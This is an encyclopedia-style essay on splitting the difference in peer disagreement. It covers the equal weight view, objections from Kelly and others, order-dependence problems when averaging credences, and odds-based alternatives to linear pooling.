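# Splitting the difference with a peer: the averaging rule for disagreement and its flaws

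## The midpoint rule and the argument for giving a peer equal weight

Under the midpoint rule, two peers who assign different probabilities to the same claim should each move to the average of the two figures on learning the other's. Peers here are people who have the same evidence about a question and judge such questions equally well. Philosophers also call the rule splitting the difference, straight averaging or linear pooling. It comes from a debate in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and reasonable belief, that grew quickly in the 2000s. People usually link it to the equal weight view, on which a peer's assessment deserves the same weight as your own, though philosophers disagree about whether that view commits anyone to averaging. Views on which you should move towards a peer who disagrees with you are called "conciliatory", while those that allow you, at least sometimes, to stay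 put are called "steadfast".

### The restaurant bill

The standard example comes from the philosopher David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each person owes $43. Your friend does the same sum and becomes highly confident that each owes $45. You two have done this many times. You usually agree, and when you don't, your friend is right as often as you are. Neither of you is especially tired tonight, has drunk more wine than the other, or feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks you should now give $43 and $45 roughly equal credence.

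A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defines your friend as your epistemic peer if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken, given that you disagree about the claim. Other writers instead define peers by equal intelligence, care and familiarity with the evidence. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a credence of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Under conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning, your credence in H after you learn E equals your previous credence in H given E.

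Some invented frequencies show how conditionalization handles the bill. Suppose that in 100 dinners you and your friend agree on the correct share 80 times, agree on a wrong one 10 times, and disagree 10 times, with each of you right in five of the disagreements. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, uses the same proportions for two copy-editors counting mistakes in a text. Before your friend speaks, you should be 0.85 confident in your answer of $43, which is odds of about 5.7 to 1. If your friend says "$45", your credence drops to 0.5 and your odds to 1 to 1, because you are right in five of the ten dinners where you disagree. If your friend says "$43" instead, your credence rises to about 0.89, because you are right in 80 of the 90 dinners where you agree.

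Under the midpoint rule, if your credence is p and your peer's is q, you both adopt (p + q)/2. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* gives the usual example, in which you are at 0.8, your peer is at 0.2, and you should each move to 0.5. In the restaurant case, suppose you give 0.8 to $43 and 0.1 to $45, while your friend gives 0.1 to $43 and 0.8 to $45. Averaging puts both of you at 0.45 for each answer, which fits Christensen's verdict, and leaves 0.1 for the possibility that you both made a mistake.

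The midpoint rule is attractive partly because it covers disagreements in which neither peer flatly contradicts the other. Christensen imagines two meteorologists with equally good records who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. He thinks the more confident forecaster should lower the estimate, and the midpoint rule sets the new figure at 50%. Thomas Kelly, a critic of the equal weight view, points out that its defenders need numbers like these. When an atheist and an agnostic disagree, suspending judgment is hardly a compromise, since the agnostic has already done so. If their credences in God's existence are 0.1 and 0.5, the compromise is 0.3, as Kelly (2011) works out on the view's behalf in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*.

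### The horse race and the long series

Intuitions about restaurant bills don't settle much on their own. The best-known argument for equal weight is Elga's *reductio*. He supposes that you may favour your own judgment and derives an absurd conclusion.

You and a friend watch a race between Horse A and Horse B. Beforehand, you regard the friend as just as good a judge of races as you are. You become confident that A won, and your friend becomes equally confident that B won. If it were reasonable for you to be 70% confident that you got it right, you would have gained some evidence that you are the better judge, because you would have evidence that you called this race correctly and your friend didn't. But all you have found out since watching the race is that the two of you disagree.

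Elga makes the absurdity clearer by extending the case to a long series of races. You and your friend judge them all, with no outside information about the results, and then compare your judgments. If you should be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, then over many disagreements you should become extremely confident that your record is better. If the cases are independent, twenty disagreements would make you about 95% sure that you were right in more than half of them, and a hundred would make you more than 99.9% sure. You would have gone from considering your friend an equal to considering yourself the better judge, just by checking your opinions against themselves. Elga compares this with someone who concludes that their colour vision is reliable by looking at many walls and noting that each one is the colour it appears to be. Epistemologists call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

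The argument opposes two views. On the extra weight view, you may give your own assessment more weight than a peer's because it is yours, so you move towards the peer, but less than half way. On the right-reasons view, you may hold your ground if you read the evidence correctly, and your peer should move instead. Elga replies to the right-reasons view that the absurdity remains even if you judged the races far more accurately than your friend, because comparing your verdicts gives you no evidence that you did.

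This argument seems close to decisive against the extra weight view. Your friend could reason the same way from the same list of disagreements and conclude, with equal justification, that you are the worse judge. It is less clear that the argument supports any particular formula. In Elga's races, the two people are equally confident of opposite conclusions, and the verdict is that you should think yourselves equally likely to be right. That doesn't settle how confident two people should end up if one starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.6.

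### Does equal weight mean averaging?

Elga's official statement of the equal weight view uses a conditional probability, not an average. In its general form, your new credence in a disputed claim H should be P(H | C), where P is your prior credence and C is whatever you have learned about the circumstances in which you and your advisor evaluated H.

"Prior" means setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question and what you know of your friend's, and not necessarily earlier in time. The circumstances can include how much scratch paper each of you had, how much coffee you drank, how confident you both felt, and whether the sum involved carrying many 1s, if you know your friend tends to forget them. They exclude the detailed chain of reasoning that led to your answer. Otherwise you would have to think the problem through again to apply the view, and the view would become ordinary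 conditionalization on everything you have learned.

How confident you should be that your friend is wrong depends on the circumstances of the disagreement. Suppose you believed beforehand that, if the two of you disagreed in very hot weather, your friend would be wrong 80% of the time. When you do disagree on a very hot day, you should be 80% confident that your friend is wrong. The same reasoning applies to absurd answers. If you make the share of a modest dinner $28 and your friend makes it $280, you probably expected beforehand that any answer you found insane would be wrong, so you can favour your own. If your friend finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has been right in about half of such disputes, Elga accepts that you should be 50% confident in your answer. Bogardus (2009), in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, finds this deeply implausible, arguing that you can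 sometimes simply see that an answer is false, whatever the track record. Bogardus still defends equal weight, but takes no position on whether it requires splitting the difference.

Elga, for his part, denies that the view calls for averaging in general. The philosopher Alastair Wilson reads him as committed to it anyway, at least between people who count each other as peers on everything. Wilson (2009), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, starts from the observation that Elga's formula on its own has nothing to do with equal weight. Your prior credences could be such that you always stick to your opinion when you disagree with Alice, or always defer to Bob, and you could still satisfy the formula. The equality enters only with the definition of a peer, which fixes your prior credence of being right in a neutral disagreement at 50%. Wilson then notes that Elga's only stated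 reason for rejecting a general policy of averaging is that someone might be your peer in arithmetic and not on euthanasia. Take that reason away and averaging seems to be what remains. Nor does Elga offer any other recipe for turning equal weight into a number. (Wilson's aim in pinning averaging on Elga is to attack it: combined with conditionalization, averaging makes your final credence depend on the order in which opinions and evidence reach you.)

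In Wilson's example, one person is 30% sure that the world will end tomorrow, a peer is 70% sure, and both move to 50%. But pairs that are symmetric around 0.5, such as this one or the familiar 0.8 and 0.2, can't show that averaging is the right rule. Let f(p, q) be the credence that two peers should both adopt. If it doesn't matter whose credence is whose, then f(p, q) = f(q, p). If the method also treats a claim and its negation alike, then f(1 − p, 1 − q) = 1 − f(p, q). When q = 1 − p, these conditions give f(p, 1 − p) = 1 − f(p, 1 − p), so f(p, 1 − p) = 0.5. Every method that meets both conditions therefore agrees with averaging on symmetric pairs, and only pairs that aren't symmetric around 0.5 can distinguish the methods.

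In a short blog post, *The equal weight view*, Alexander Pruss (2015) separates two ideas that usually go together: that you shouldn't favour your credence because it is yours, and that each person should move towards the other. The first requires only a method that ignores whose credence is whose, and such a method could yield a figure above both credences or below both. Suppose you calculate your share of a bill as $14.53 and are 0.96 confident, and your companion also gets $14.53 and is 0.94 confident. Under the midpoint rule, you should move to 0.95 and so become slightly less sure. Pruss thinks you should obviously become more sure, since two people who both made mistakes would be unlikely to get the same amount. The midpoint rule also fails when one credence is below 0.5. If you are 0.8 confident that some statistic is 4.884764447 and a colleague gets the identical figure but is only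 0.4 confident in it, your confidence should still go up.

In the invented dinners, too, conditionalizing on your friend's agreement took you from 0.85 to 0.89, whereas averaging 0.85 with 0.85 would have left you at 0.85. Christensen argues similarly in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* that if you are at 0.92, having already allowed for your own fallibility, and a peer is at 0.91, you should probably go above 0.92. He holds that this is compatible both with giving your peer equal weight and with Elga's view. A linear average can never exceed both credences, as Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, where they propose Upco, a rule that multiplies the two people's odds instead.

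The case for reading Elga as an averager is therefore weaker than the popularity of that reading suggests. Wilson is right that "your prior conditional credence" gives little help to someone who wants to know what number to adopt, and averaging is the obvious way to supply one. Pruss doubts that any general formula exists. He would instead have people model how each of them reached their figure and what kinds of error they were liable to make.

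### Convictions, and Ann and Beth

An older worry applies to every form of the equal weight view. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree widely on most questions in politics, ethics and philosophy. If you count them as peers and give each of their opinions the same weight as your own, you will have to suspend judgment on nearly everything controversial. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness and admits that it makes the view look absurd.

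His reply is that you have fewer peers than you think. Ann and Beth are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Ann regards Beth as intelligent, honest and well informed, but thinks she is wrong about most of the related questions they have discussed, such as whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights play a large part in correct ethics. So when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion and asks who would be more likely to get that question right, she picks herself. Beth presumably does the same. Since neither counts the other as a peer on abortion, neither has to split the difference.

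Multiplication is different. You can judge your friend's arithmetic from training and past results without first deciding what 5,243,324 × 922 comes to.

An obvious objection is that Ann has only moved the disagreement back a step, because the views about souls and rights for which she marks Beth down are also in dispute. She ought to treat the whole cluster as a single question and ask how reliable Beth is on that. Elga answers that there is then no fact about how reliable Ann thinks Beth is. To set aside the cluster, Ann must set aside most of her moral and political outlook, including her opinions about what makes someone good at ethics. That leaves her with no definite basis for rating Beth, so the equal weight view gives no verdict.

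This defends the view against the charge of absurdity, but it establishes less than it may first appear to. Ann keeps her convictions because the view doesn't apply to her case, which doesn't show that she is entitled to them. Elga also concedes that two people who share most of their outlook and differ only on abortion and a few related matters may well be peers, and that the view then requires them to give ground. And if 99 people whom you really count as peers have independently reached a different answer, he thinks their judgment should far outweigh yours, as it plainly would in arithmetic.

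### What the shared evidence supports

An opponent of equal weight can accept that your opinion is no better as evidence than your peer's. *Formulating Theories of Peer Disagreement* (2011), a blog post, says that the best rival views treat the two opinions symmetrically but also count the evidence you were both assessing.

Kelly's main objection starts from a case in which you and a peer share a substantial body of evidence about a hypothesis. Your credence is 0.2 and your peer's is 0.8. The evidence supports 0.2, and you hold that credence because you read the evidence correctly. Under the midpoint rule, you both move to 0.5, and you would do so whatever the evidence supported. Kelly grants that you should move a little but finds it implausible that you and your peer should revise by the same amount. After you talk, your total evidence consists of the original evidence plus two facts about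 what each of you believed, and under the rule those two facts alone determine your new credences.

Kelly also considers two peers who both misjudge the evidence. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one peer is at 0.7 and the other at 0.9, so they converge on 0.8. If splitting the difference makes a credence reasonable, their 0.8 is reasonable even though it is the average of two mistakes. Kelly then reduces the group to one person. If the opinions of four peers, or three, or two, settle what you should believe, it is hard to see why your own opinion shouldn't settle it when only you have considered the matter. Any conclusion you reached would then be reasonable.

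Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, holds that what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and the higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well people have judged the original evidence. Peers' opinions still count on this view. A mathematician with a sound proof, for example, should lose some confidence if every colleague who checks it declares it faulty. As more peers reach their opinions independently, those opinions can come to outweigh all the other evidence. Kelly agrees with Elga's verdict in the horse race, because the evidence there is how things looked to each spectator, and once pooled it favours neither horse.

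Kelly also has a reply to the bootstrapping argument. Elga begins by supposing that you should be 70% confident that you are right in every disagreement. Kelly rejects any fixed figure, because how confident you should be depends on what the evidence supports in each case. If a fellow student who impressed you at the first meeting of a seminar spends the rest of the term defending weak arguments, you may reasonably stop regarding that person as a peer, provided the arguments really are weak. Elga would want some independent sign that you are the better judge. The main question is whether reading the evidence well can make your confidence reasonable even though reading it badly would have felt the same. Kelly thinks it can, and people who find Elga's argument compelling tend to disagree with him on this point.

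Christensen bases his reply on a principle he calls Independence: in deciding how seriously to take someone's disagreement about a claim, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion of that claim. Without some restriction of this kind, anyone could dismiss a roomful of experts by reasoning that the claim is true, so the experts must be mistaken. Kelly's cases seem to show that following Independence means discarding evidence, but Christensen denies this. He argues that conciliation is the correct response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and isn't meant to correct every earlier mistake. The two people who end up at 0.8 have responded properly to their disagreement but are still unreasonable, because they had already misjudged the original evidence. The person who correctly began at 0.2 and moved to 0.5 has done nothing wrong, because the disagreement was misleading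 evidence and she responded to it properly.

Christensen credits Kelly with the puzzle of how one person in the first case can be reasonable and the other not, when both now have the same evidence and the same credence of 0.5. He answers that the evidence differs in its force for each of them, because another person's opinion can serve as a check on your thinking but your own opinion can't check itself. For the person who started at 0.2, the original evidence supports 0.2 and the peer's dissent is a reason to go higher. For the person who started at 0.8, the original evidence and the peer's opinion are both reasons to go lower, towards 0.2. This answer is ingenious and seems right about checks, but it considerably limits the midpoint rule. Christensen says he isn't sure that the person who began at 0.8 has any fully rational option short of going back and correcting the original error, so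 the midpoint can't be the whole of what that person ought to believe.

Justin's 2025 paper defends conciliation by dividing it into four claims: (1) peers are equally well placed to have accurate beliefs about the matter; (2) reasons for discounting a peer must be independent of the disputed reasoning; (3) the two beliefs deserve equal weight; and (4) evidence of your own unreliability should change your belief about the question itself. The division matters because it separates how likely each of you is to be right, the subject of the third claim, from what you should then believe, which only the fourth addresses.

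Justin considers David Enoch's argument against equal weight itself. Enoch argues that you can't help starting from your own beliefs, so you may treat a disagreement as your peer's mistake and lower your opinion of the peer more than your opinion of yourself. Justin objects that this uses the disagreement twice, once to lower your opinion of the peer and once to reduce your own confidence. He adds that a general awareness that you are fallible is different from evidence that one of you has actually made a mistake.

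Kelly's complaint about ignored evidence falls under the fourth claim. Justin argues, without trying to refute it, that it is a problem for every theory of higher-order evidence, that the question remains open, and that conciliation probably follows if such evidence should affect our beliefs at all. This is fair as far as it goes, though someone persuaded by Kelly will feel that the objection still stands, now against theories of higher-order evidence in general.

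Justin treats straight averaging as one interpretation among several and declines to endorse it, but he uses it to answer the objection that conciliation defeats itself. Critics say that philosophers who are peers disagree about conciliation, so by its own standard they ought to suspend judgment on it. Averaging need not have that result. If eight peers give conciliation a probability of 0.8 and two give it 0.1, the average is 0.66, and all ten can still think it more likely true than not.

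## Why the order of opinions and evidence changes the result

Averaging is simple when ten peers all state their credences at the same moment. More often, people hear from one another at different times and learn other things in between, and the midpoint rule can then give different credences depending on the order in which these things happen. Wilson compares this to a shop selling a $100 tree with two discounts, 20% off and $5 off. The tree costs $75 if the 20% is taken off first and $76 if the $5 is taken off first. The shop can charge the higher price, but it is harder to accept that your confidence in a coin's bias should depend on whether you spoke to a colleague before or after you saw it land.

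Two operations commute if you can swap their order without changing the result. Averaging with one peer doesn't commute with averaging with another, and averaging doesn't commute with conditionalizing on evidence. These failures have separate causes, and the first is much easier to repair.

### Meeting peers one at a time

In an example from Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence* (2013), Anna is 0.5 confident that the local cinema is showing *The Hobbit* tonight. She asks Beccy, a peer whose credence is 0.1, and moves to 0.3. Later she asks Claire, a peer whose credence is 0.9, and moves to 0.6. If she had asked Claire first, she would have moved to 0.7, and then to 0.4 after asking Beccy. So whether Anna ends up thinking the film is probably on depends on the order in which she hears the same two opinions. Averaging all three credences at once gives 0.5.

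Suppose you start with credence c and meet peers with credences p₁, p₂ and so on. After one meeting your credence is c/2 + p₁/2, and after two it is c/4 + p₁/4 + p₂/2. Each meeting halves the existing weights and gives the new peer a weight of 1/2. After n meetings, the last peer has a weight of 1/2, the one before has 1/4, and your starting credence has 1/2ⁿ, so by the tenth meeting your own reading of the evidence makes up less than a thousandth of your opinion. In Anna's case, swapping the order changes the result by a quarter of the difference between her two peers' credences, or 0.8/4 = 0.2, whatever her starting credence.

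Giving your own opinion more weight shrinks the effect but doesn't remove it. If Anna counts her current opinion twice as heavily as each new peer's, she ends at 0.54 or 0.46, depending on the order. In general, if you give each new peer a fixed weight w, the two orders differ by w² times the gap between the peers. The order makes no difference only if you ignore both peers or they agree with each other. The same problem arises with estimates other than probabilities. Suppose Anna thinks a bear is 100 metres away. If she averages her estimate with a peer's estimate of 80 metres, then averages the result with another's of 120, she ends at 105 metres. In the reverse order, she ends at 95.

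### What a defender of averaging can say

A conciliationist could reply that order sometimes affects what you should believe. Perhaps it does when early evidence changes how you should interpret later evidence, but nothing Beccy tells Anna affects how Anna should interpret what Claire says. Gardiner adds that this reply is especially awkward for conciliationists because it allows two different credences to be reasonable on the same evidence. Conciliationists often motivate their view with the uniqueness thesis, that a body of evidence supports at most one credence in a given claim.

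If Anna's own credences are part of her evidence, then her evidence differs between the two orders, since she was at 0.3 when she met Claire in one and at 0.5 in the other. But then she could create evidence for a claim by believing it at random. We would also expect her to finish higher after passing through 0.7 than after passing through 0.3, and she finishes lower.

Appealing to the size of each disagreement is more promising. Suppose Anna starts at 0.2 and her peers are at 0.8 and 0.6. If she meets the more confident peer first, she faces a gap of 0.6 and then one of 0.1, and ends at 0.55. In the other order she faces two gaps of 0.4 and ends at 0.6. A very large gap can be a reason to think less of the other person's judgment, so the two orders may count as different experiences. In the original case, though, Anna faces a gap of 0.4 and then one of 0.6 in both orders, with only the directions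 reversed. And if she starts at 0.5 with peers at 0.4 and 0.6, the gaps are small, but she still ends at either 0.525 or 0.475 depending on the order. If gaps that small were reason enough to downgrade a peer, she would seldom have reason to conciliate with anyone.

Someone might also object that Claire is no longer Anna's peer when they meet, because Anna has heard from Beccy and Claire hasn't. Gardiner replies that if peers must have such closely matched evidence, almost nobody has any, and conciliationists would then need a rule for near-peers. The natural rule is to move less than halfway, but with fixed weights the order still affects the result. Kuan (2020), in *Beyond linear conciliation*, imagines two members of a scientific panel who talk privately and then announce that they have become superior to all their colleagues.

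That would be absurd, but the reply is partly right. Anna's 0.3 already reflects Beccy's opinion as well as her own, so it should count for more than Claire's 0.9. If Anna gives it exactly twice the weight of Claire's, the order effect disappears.

This is in effect what Stewart Cohen proposes in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*. Cohen argues that if you split the difference with every peer you meet, you give each newcomer more weight than the last, which is hardly in the spirit of equal weight. You should instead keep a running average over everyone you have met. If your current credence combines n opinions, including your own, then on meeting the next peer you should move to

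(n × your current credence + the peer's credence)/(n + 1).

Multiplying the current average by n, the number of opinions in it, recovers their sum, and a sum is the same in any order. Anna starts at 0.5. If she meets the peer at 0.1 first, she moves to 0.3 and then to (2 × 0.3 + 0.9)/3 = 0.5. If she meets the peer at 0.9 first, she moves to 0.7 and then to (2 × 0.7 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5. In Cohen's example, someone at 0.9 meets peers at 0.1 and 0.7. Repeated splitting leads to 0.6 if the peer at 0.1 comes first and 0.45 if the peer at 0.7 does, while the running average is about 0.57 in either order.

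Gardiner considers the same proposal and thinks it demands a lot of Anna, who would have to remember whom she has consulted, what they thought at the time, and what she would think without them. Kuan doubts that anyone who had consulted twenty peers at different times could manage it. These objections overstate the burden in the simplest case, where Anna needs to remember only her current credence and the number of opinions averaged into it. The task gets much harder once her peers have been talking to each other.

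Suppose Claire began at 0.9 but has already averaged with Beccy, so she tells Anna 0.5. Anna is at 0.3 after averaging with Beccy too. If Anna counts Claire's figure as one opinion, she moves to 0.37. If she learns that it combines two opinions and counts it twice, she moves to 0.4, but she has then counted Beccy twice. To get to 0.5, she has to know that the other opinion in Claire's figure was Beccy's and remove it. Beccy may also have consulted other people, who may have consulted others before that.

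Anna's own reading of the evidence could end up as a tiny part of her opinion, outweighed by the opinions of people she has never met. She would also have to keep count of the peers who agreed with her, since their opinions should limit how far she moves when she next meets someone who disagrees. Gardiner grants that many good epistemic norms are hard to follow. The complaint is more that nobody forms opinions this way, so conciliation has less claim to be common sense.

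Those drawbacks are real, but anyone who treats opinions as evidence has to avoid counting the same opinion twice, whatever formula they use. Cohen seems right that the order effect comes from misapplying equal weight.

### Averaging and ordinary evidence

A running average doesn't help when you learn a fact about the world between conversations. In Wilson's main example, two peers know that a coin is either fair or biased so that it always lands heads. One has a credence of 0.8 that it is biased, and the other has a credence of 0.2. They toss it once and it lands heads. The probability of heads is 1 if the coin is biased and 0.5 if it is fair, so conditionalization changes a credence of p that the coin is biased to p/(p + 0.5(1 − p)).

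If the peers average before the toss, both are at 0.5, and seeing heads raises both to 0.667. If they see the toss land heads first, one goes from 0.8 to 0.889 and the other from 0.2 to 0.333. Averaging then puts both at 0.611.

The results differ because the peers gave heads different probabilities. The peer at 0.8 gave it 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the peer at 0.2 gave it 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Averaging and then conditionalizing gives (0.8 + 0.2)/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.667. This equals a weighted average of the peers' updated credences, 0.889 and 0.333, in which the first peer has 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60% of the weight. If they conditionalize before averaging, each peer has 50%.

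The order therefore matters unless the peers gave the evidence the same probability beforehand or agree about the claim after learning the evidence. If the coin had landed tails, both would know that it was fair, so it wouldn't matter when they talked.

Wilson also tries other pairs of credences with a midpoint of 0.5:

| Credences in the bias before the toss | Credences after heads | Result if they average after the toss | Result if they average before it |
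|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.750 and 0.571 | 0.661 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.889 and 0.333 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.947 and 0.182 | 0.565 | 0.667 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.995 and 0.020 | 0.507 | 0.667 |

(The paper misprints 0.571 as 0.5701 and has small errors in the figures for the last pair.) The further apart the peers' opinions are at the start, the more the result depends on whether they average them before or after getting the evidence.

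You could close the gap by weighting the two opinions 60% and 40% when you average them after the toss. This would treat the toss as a small test of whose opinion about the coin to trust, which seems reasonable, but it would abandon the midpoint rule.

In *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, Jehle and Fitelson (2009) make it a basic requirement that any Bayesian version of equal weight commute with conditionalization, so that peers get the same result whether they average before or after learning the evidence. In their counterexample, two peers both think that p is slight evidence against q. Learning p would lower one peer's credence in q from 0.4 to 0.33 and the other's from 0.7 to 0.69. If they learn p and then average, they reach 0.51. If they first average their credences in every combination of p and q, their credence in q is 0.55, and learning p raises it to 0.59, so averaging has made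 them treat p as evidence for q.

Order dependence also makes people easy to manipulate. Kuan imagines two historians, Albert and Bridget, who assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the claim that Aaron Kosminski was Jack the Ripper. New evidence would raise Albert's probability to 0.95 and Bridget's to 0.25. If they see it before they average, they end at 0.6, and if they see it afterwards, they end at 0.67. A third historian who has the evidence and wants them to blame Kosminski can therefore leave them more confident of his guilt by withholding it until they have averaged.

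### Learning both things at once

Even if you accept order dependence, averaging and conditionalization together don't determine your new credence when the opinion and the evidence arrive at the same time. For example, you might see the coin land just as your colleague tells you the chance that it is biased.

Wilson argues that peers can't always avoid this problem by separating learning each other's opinions from learning the evidence. Suppose two peers consider whether they currently disagree about more than one thing. One gives this a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. When they say so, each learns the other's opinion and, at the same time, learns that they disagree about at least one thing, which is evidence for the claim itself. They could always average first, or take the mean of the results from the two orders, but Wilson considers such fixes ad hoc without an independent reason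 for them.

In *Conciliatory Views on Peer Disagreement and the Order of Evidence Acquisition*, Weber (2021) explains why order matters by contrasting two cases. In the first, a history professor recalls that Caesar died in 42 BC, then reads 44 BC in an encyclopedia. The professor should change the belief, but it was reasonable to trust a good memory until then. In the second, the professor studies the data carefully and concludes that Caesar would have ruined the Roman Empire if he had lived another ten or twenty years, but a colleague draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. On a conciliatory view, this disagreement indicates that the data never justified the professor's conclusion. Weber calls this the retrospective aspect of disagreement. Conditionalization can't handle it, because conditionalization adds new evidence to evidence you have already assessed, while the disagreement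 is a reason to reassess the evidence you had.

If Weber is right, what people learn from comparing opinions depends on when they compare them. Suppose two detectives, Richard and Siena, are investigating a murder. Richard's credence that the butler is guilty is 0.6, and it would rise to 0.8 if he learned that the gardener saw the butler in the billiard room just before the murder. Siena's is 0.4 and would stay there. If they hear this from the gardener and then compare opinions, they average 0.8 and 0.4 and both move to 0.6. If they compare first, they both move to 0.5, but after the interview Richard goes higher while Siena stays there, because they haven't yet discovered that they disagree about what the gardener's testimony means. Weber therefore advises peers to take in new evidence before exchanging views. When only an uncontroversial calculation remains, the advice is to exchange views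 first, because averaging the results of calculations from different starting points can leave people with incoherent credences.

The same advice applies when opinion and evidence arrive together, since you can still choose which to process first. This gives detectives a good reason to interview the gardener before they confer, but it does little to defend the midpoint rule. Wilson's two peers agree about what heads would imply, so they seem to fall under the exception and should average first. People who have already talked at the wrong time would have to reconstruct what they used to think. Weber rejects the midpoint anyway, in favour of "spreading the difference": peers at 1/4 and 3/4 should suspend judgment across that range instead of settling on 1/2. Order still matters in some cases under this rule.

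### A board that bets on its average

A group that acts on its average opinion can lose money because averaging conflicts with conditionalization. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak 2014) describes the board of Acme Corp, which is split into two equal blocs. One bloc gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory a 1/3 chance, and the other bloc reverses these figures. Everyone thinks the two outcomes are independent, and the board bets according to its members' average credence.

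A stockbroker offers the board a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs put the chance at (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9, so the board expects to gain about $560 and accepts. A year later the anvil factory has failed, so the first bet will pay only if the balloon factory succeeds. The stockbroker now offers a bet that costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails. The members' average credence in that is 1/2, so the board expects to gain $500 and accepts. It has now paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether or not the balloon factory succeeds. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered the second bet on the balloon factory succeeding instead, and made the same $1,000. A member betting alone would have refused the second bet in one of those two cases, so no member faced a guaranteed loss.

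As with the coin, the order matters because conditionalizing shifts the weights. The bloc that believed in balloons had assigned twice as high a probability to anvils failing as the other bloc had. If the board had conditionalized its original average on that failure, this bloc's opinion would have had twice the weight of the other's, and the chance of balloons succeeding would have been 5/9. The board instead averaged its members' opinions again after the failure and got 1/2, so it bought its two bets at inconsistent odds.

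If the members had adopted the average at the start and then conditionalized, they would have given balloons a 4/9 chance of failing and turned the second bet down. Two peers who split the difference once and then conditionalize are in that safer position, so Russell and colleagues call the failure plainly bad for a betting board but note that philosophers dispute how serious it is for disagreeing peers. Changing the weights wouldn't solve the board's problem, because Russell and colleagues prove that a weighted average gives the same result before or after conditionalizing only if one member has all the weight. A board that wants to keep pooling its members' current opinions needs another kind of rule, such as one that uses geometric means.

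## What averaging loses, and rules that combine odds instead

When two people compare opinions only once and no further evidence will come, order doesn't matter, but averaging can still discard things they both know.

### Two doctors and two coins

Easwaran and colleagues discuss a case of Christensen's in which a doctor works out the dose of a drug for a patient. The doctor feels very sure of the answer but settles on a credence of 0.97 to allow for slips in calculation. An equally qualified colleague, working independently and making a similar allowance, arrives at the same dose with a credence of 0.96. Under the midpoint rule, the first doctor's credence falls to 0.965 on hearing that the colleague agrees. That seems backwards, as it did for Pruss's two diners who both got $14.53.

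Easwaran and colleagues call it "synergy" when your new credence lies outside the range of the opinions being combined. To argue for allowing it, they suppose that you and a friend are each 0.8 confident that Horse A won a race. If your friend is more likely to report 0.8 when A has won than when A has lost, the report is evidence that A won, and conditionalizing on it raises your credence whatever it was before.

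Averaging can also make two events dependent when both people consider them independent. Suppose you and a peer regard two coin tosses as independent, but you think each coin has a 1/3 chance of heads and your peer thinks each has a 2/3 chance. You therefore give two heads a probability of 1/9, and your peer gives it 4/9, so the average is 5/18. Averaging also gives each coin a 1/2 chance of heads, so if the tosses were still independent, the probability of two heads would be 1/4 rather than 5/18. If you now see the first coin land heads, your credence that the second will do the same rises from 1/2 to 5/9, although you and your peer agreed that the first toss had no bearing on the second.

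This happens because the average matches the opinion of someone who thinks one of the two peers is right about both coins but can't tell which. For that person, a head on the first toss is evidence for the peer who expected heads. The mathematician Carl Wagner replied to a similar example that you should obviously average the chances for each coin first and then multiply. Easwaran and colleagues agree with his answer but see nothing in the averaging rule that leads to it.

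A third problem arises when two people are peers on some claims but not on others. You and a friend might be equally good at recognising flying mammals, and flying animals generally, while only your friend knows whether a platypus is a mammal. Jehle and Fitelson give numbers for a case with this structure. You assign 0.1 to "flying mammal", 0.2 to "flying non-mammal", 0.3 to "flightless mammal" and 0.4 to "flightless non-mammal", while your friend assigns 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. If you average only the first two, where you are peers, you both get 0.325 and 0.225. Your four probabilities then add up to 1.25 and your friend's to 0.75, instead of 1.

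You can repair the totals by adjusting the other two figures as little as possible, but the result still conflicts with conditionalization. Jehle and Fitelson also try a looser rule that only requires peers to end up near the midpoint. In their example, even this rule works only if "near" includes gaps of more than 1/16, and they found other examples where it must include gaps of more than 0.1.

### A peer's credence as evidence

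For a Bayesian, the fact that your peer's credence is q is a piece of evidence like any other, and you should conditionalize on it. In terms of odds, this means:

new odds = your odds × P(peer reports q, if the claim is true) / P(peer reports q, if the claim is false)

If you think your peer would be three times as likely to report 0.8 if the claim were true, you should triple your odds.

People rarely have the probabilities they would need to conditionalize. Easwaran and colleagues imagine that you have just met a professor from a distant university and decide to treat them as a peer. You can't have had prior opinions about the credences of someone you had never heard of. You would also need probabilities for more than 300,000 combinations, even with just two claims and two peers who state their credences in tenths. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, accept that you should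 conditionalize if you can, but think most people need a simpler formula for when they can't.

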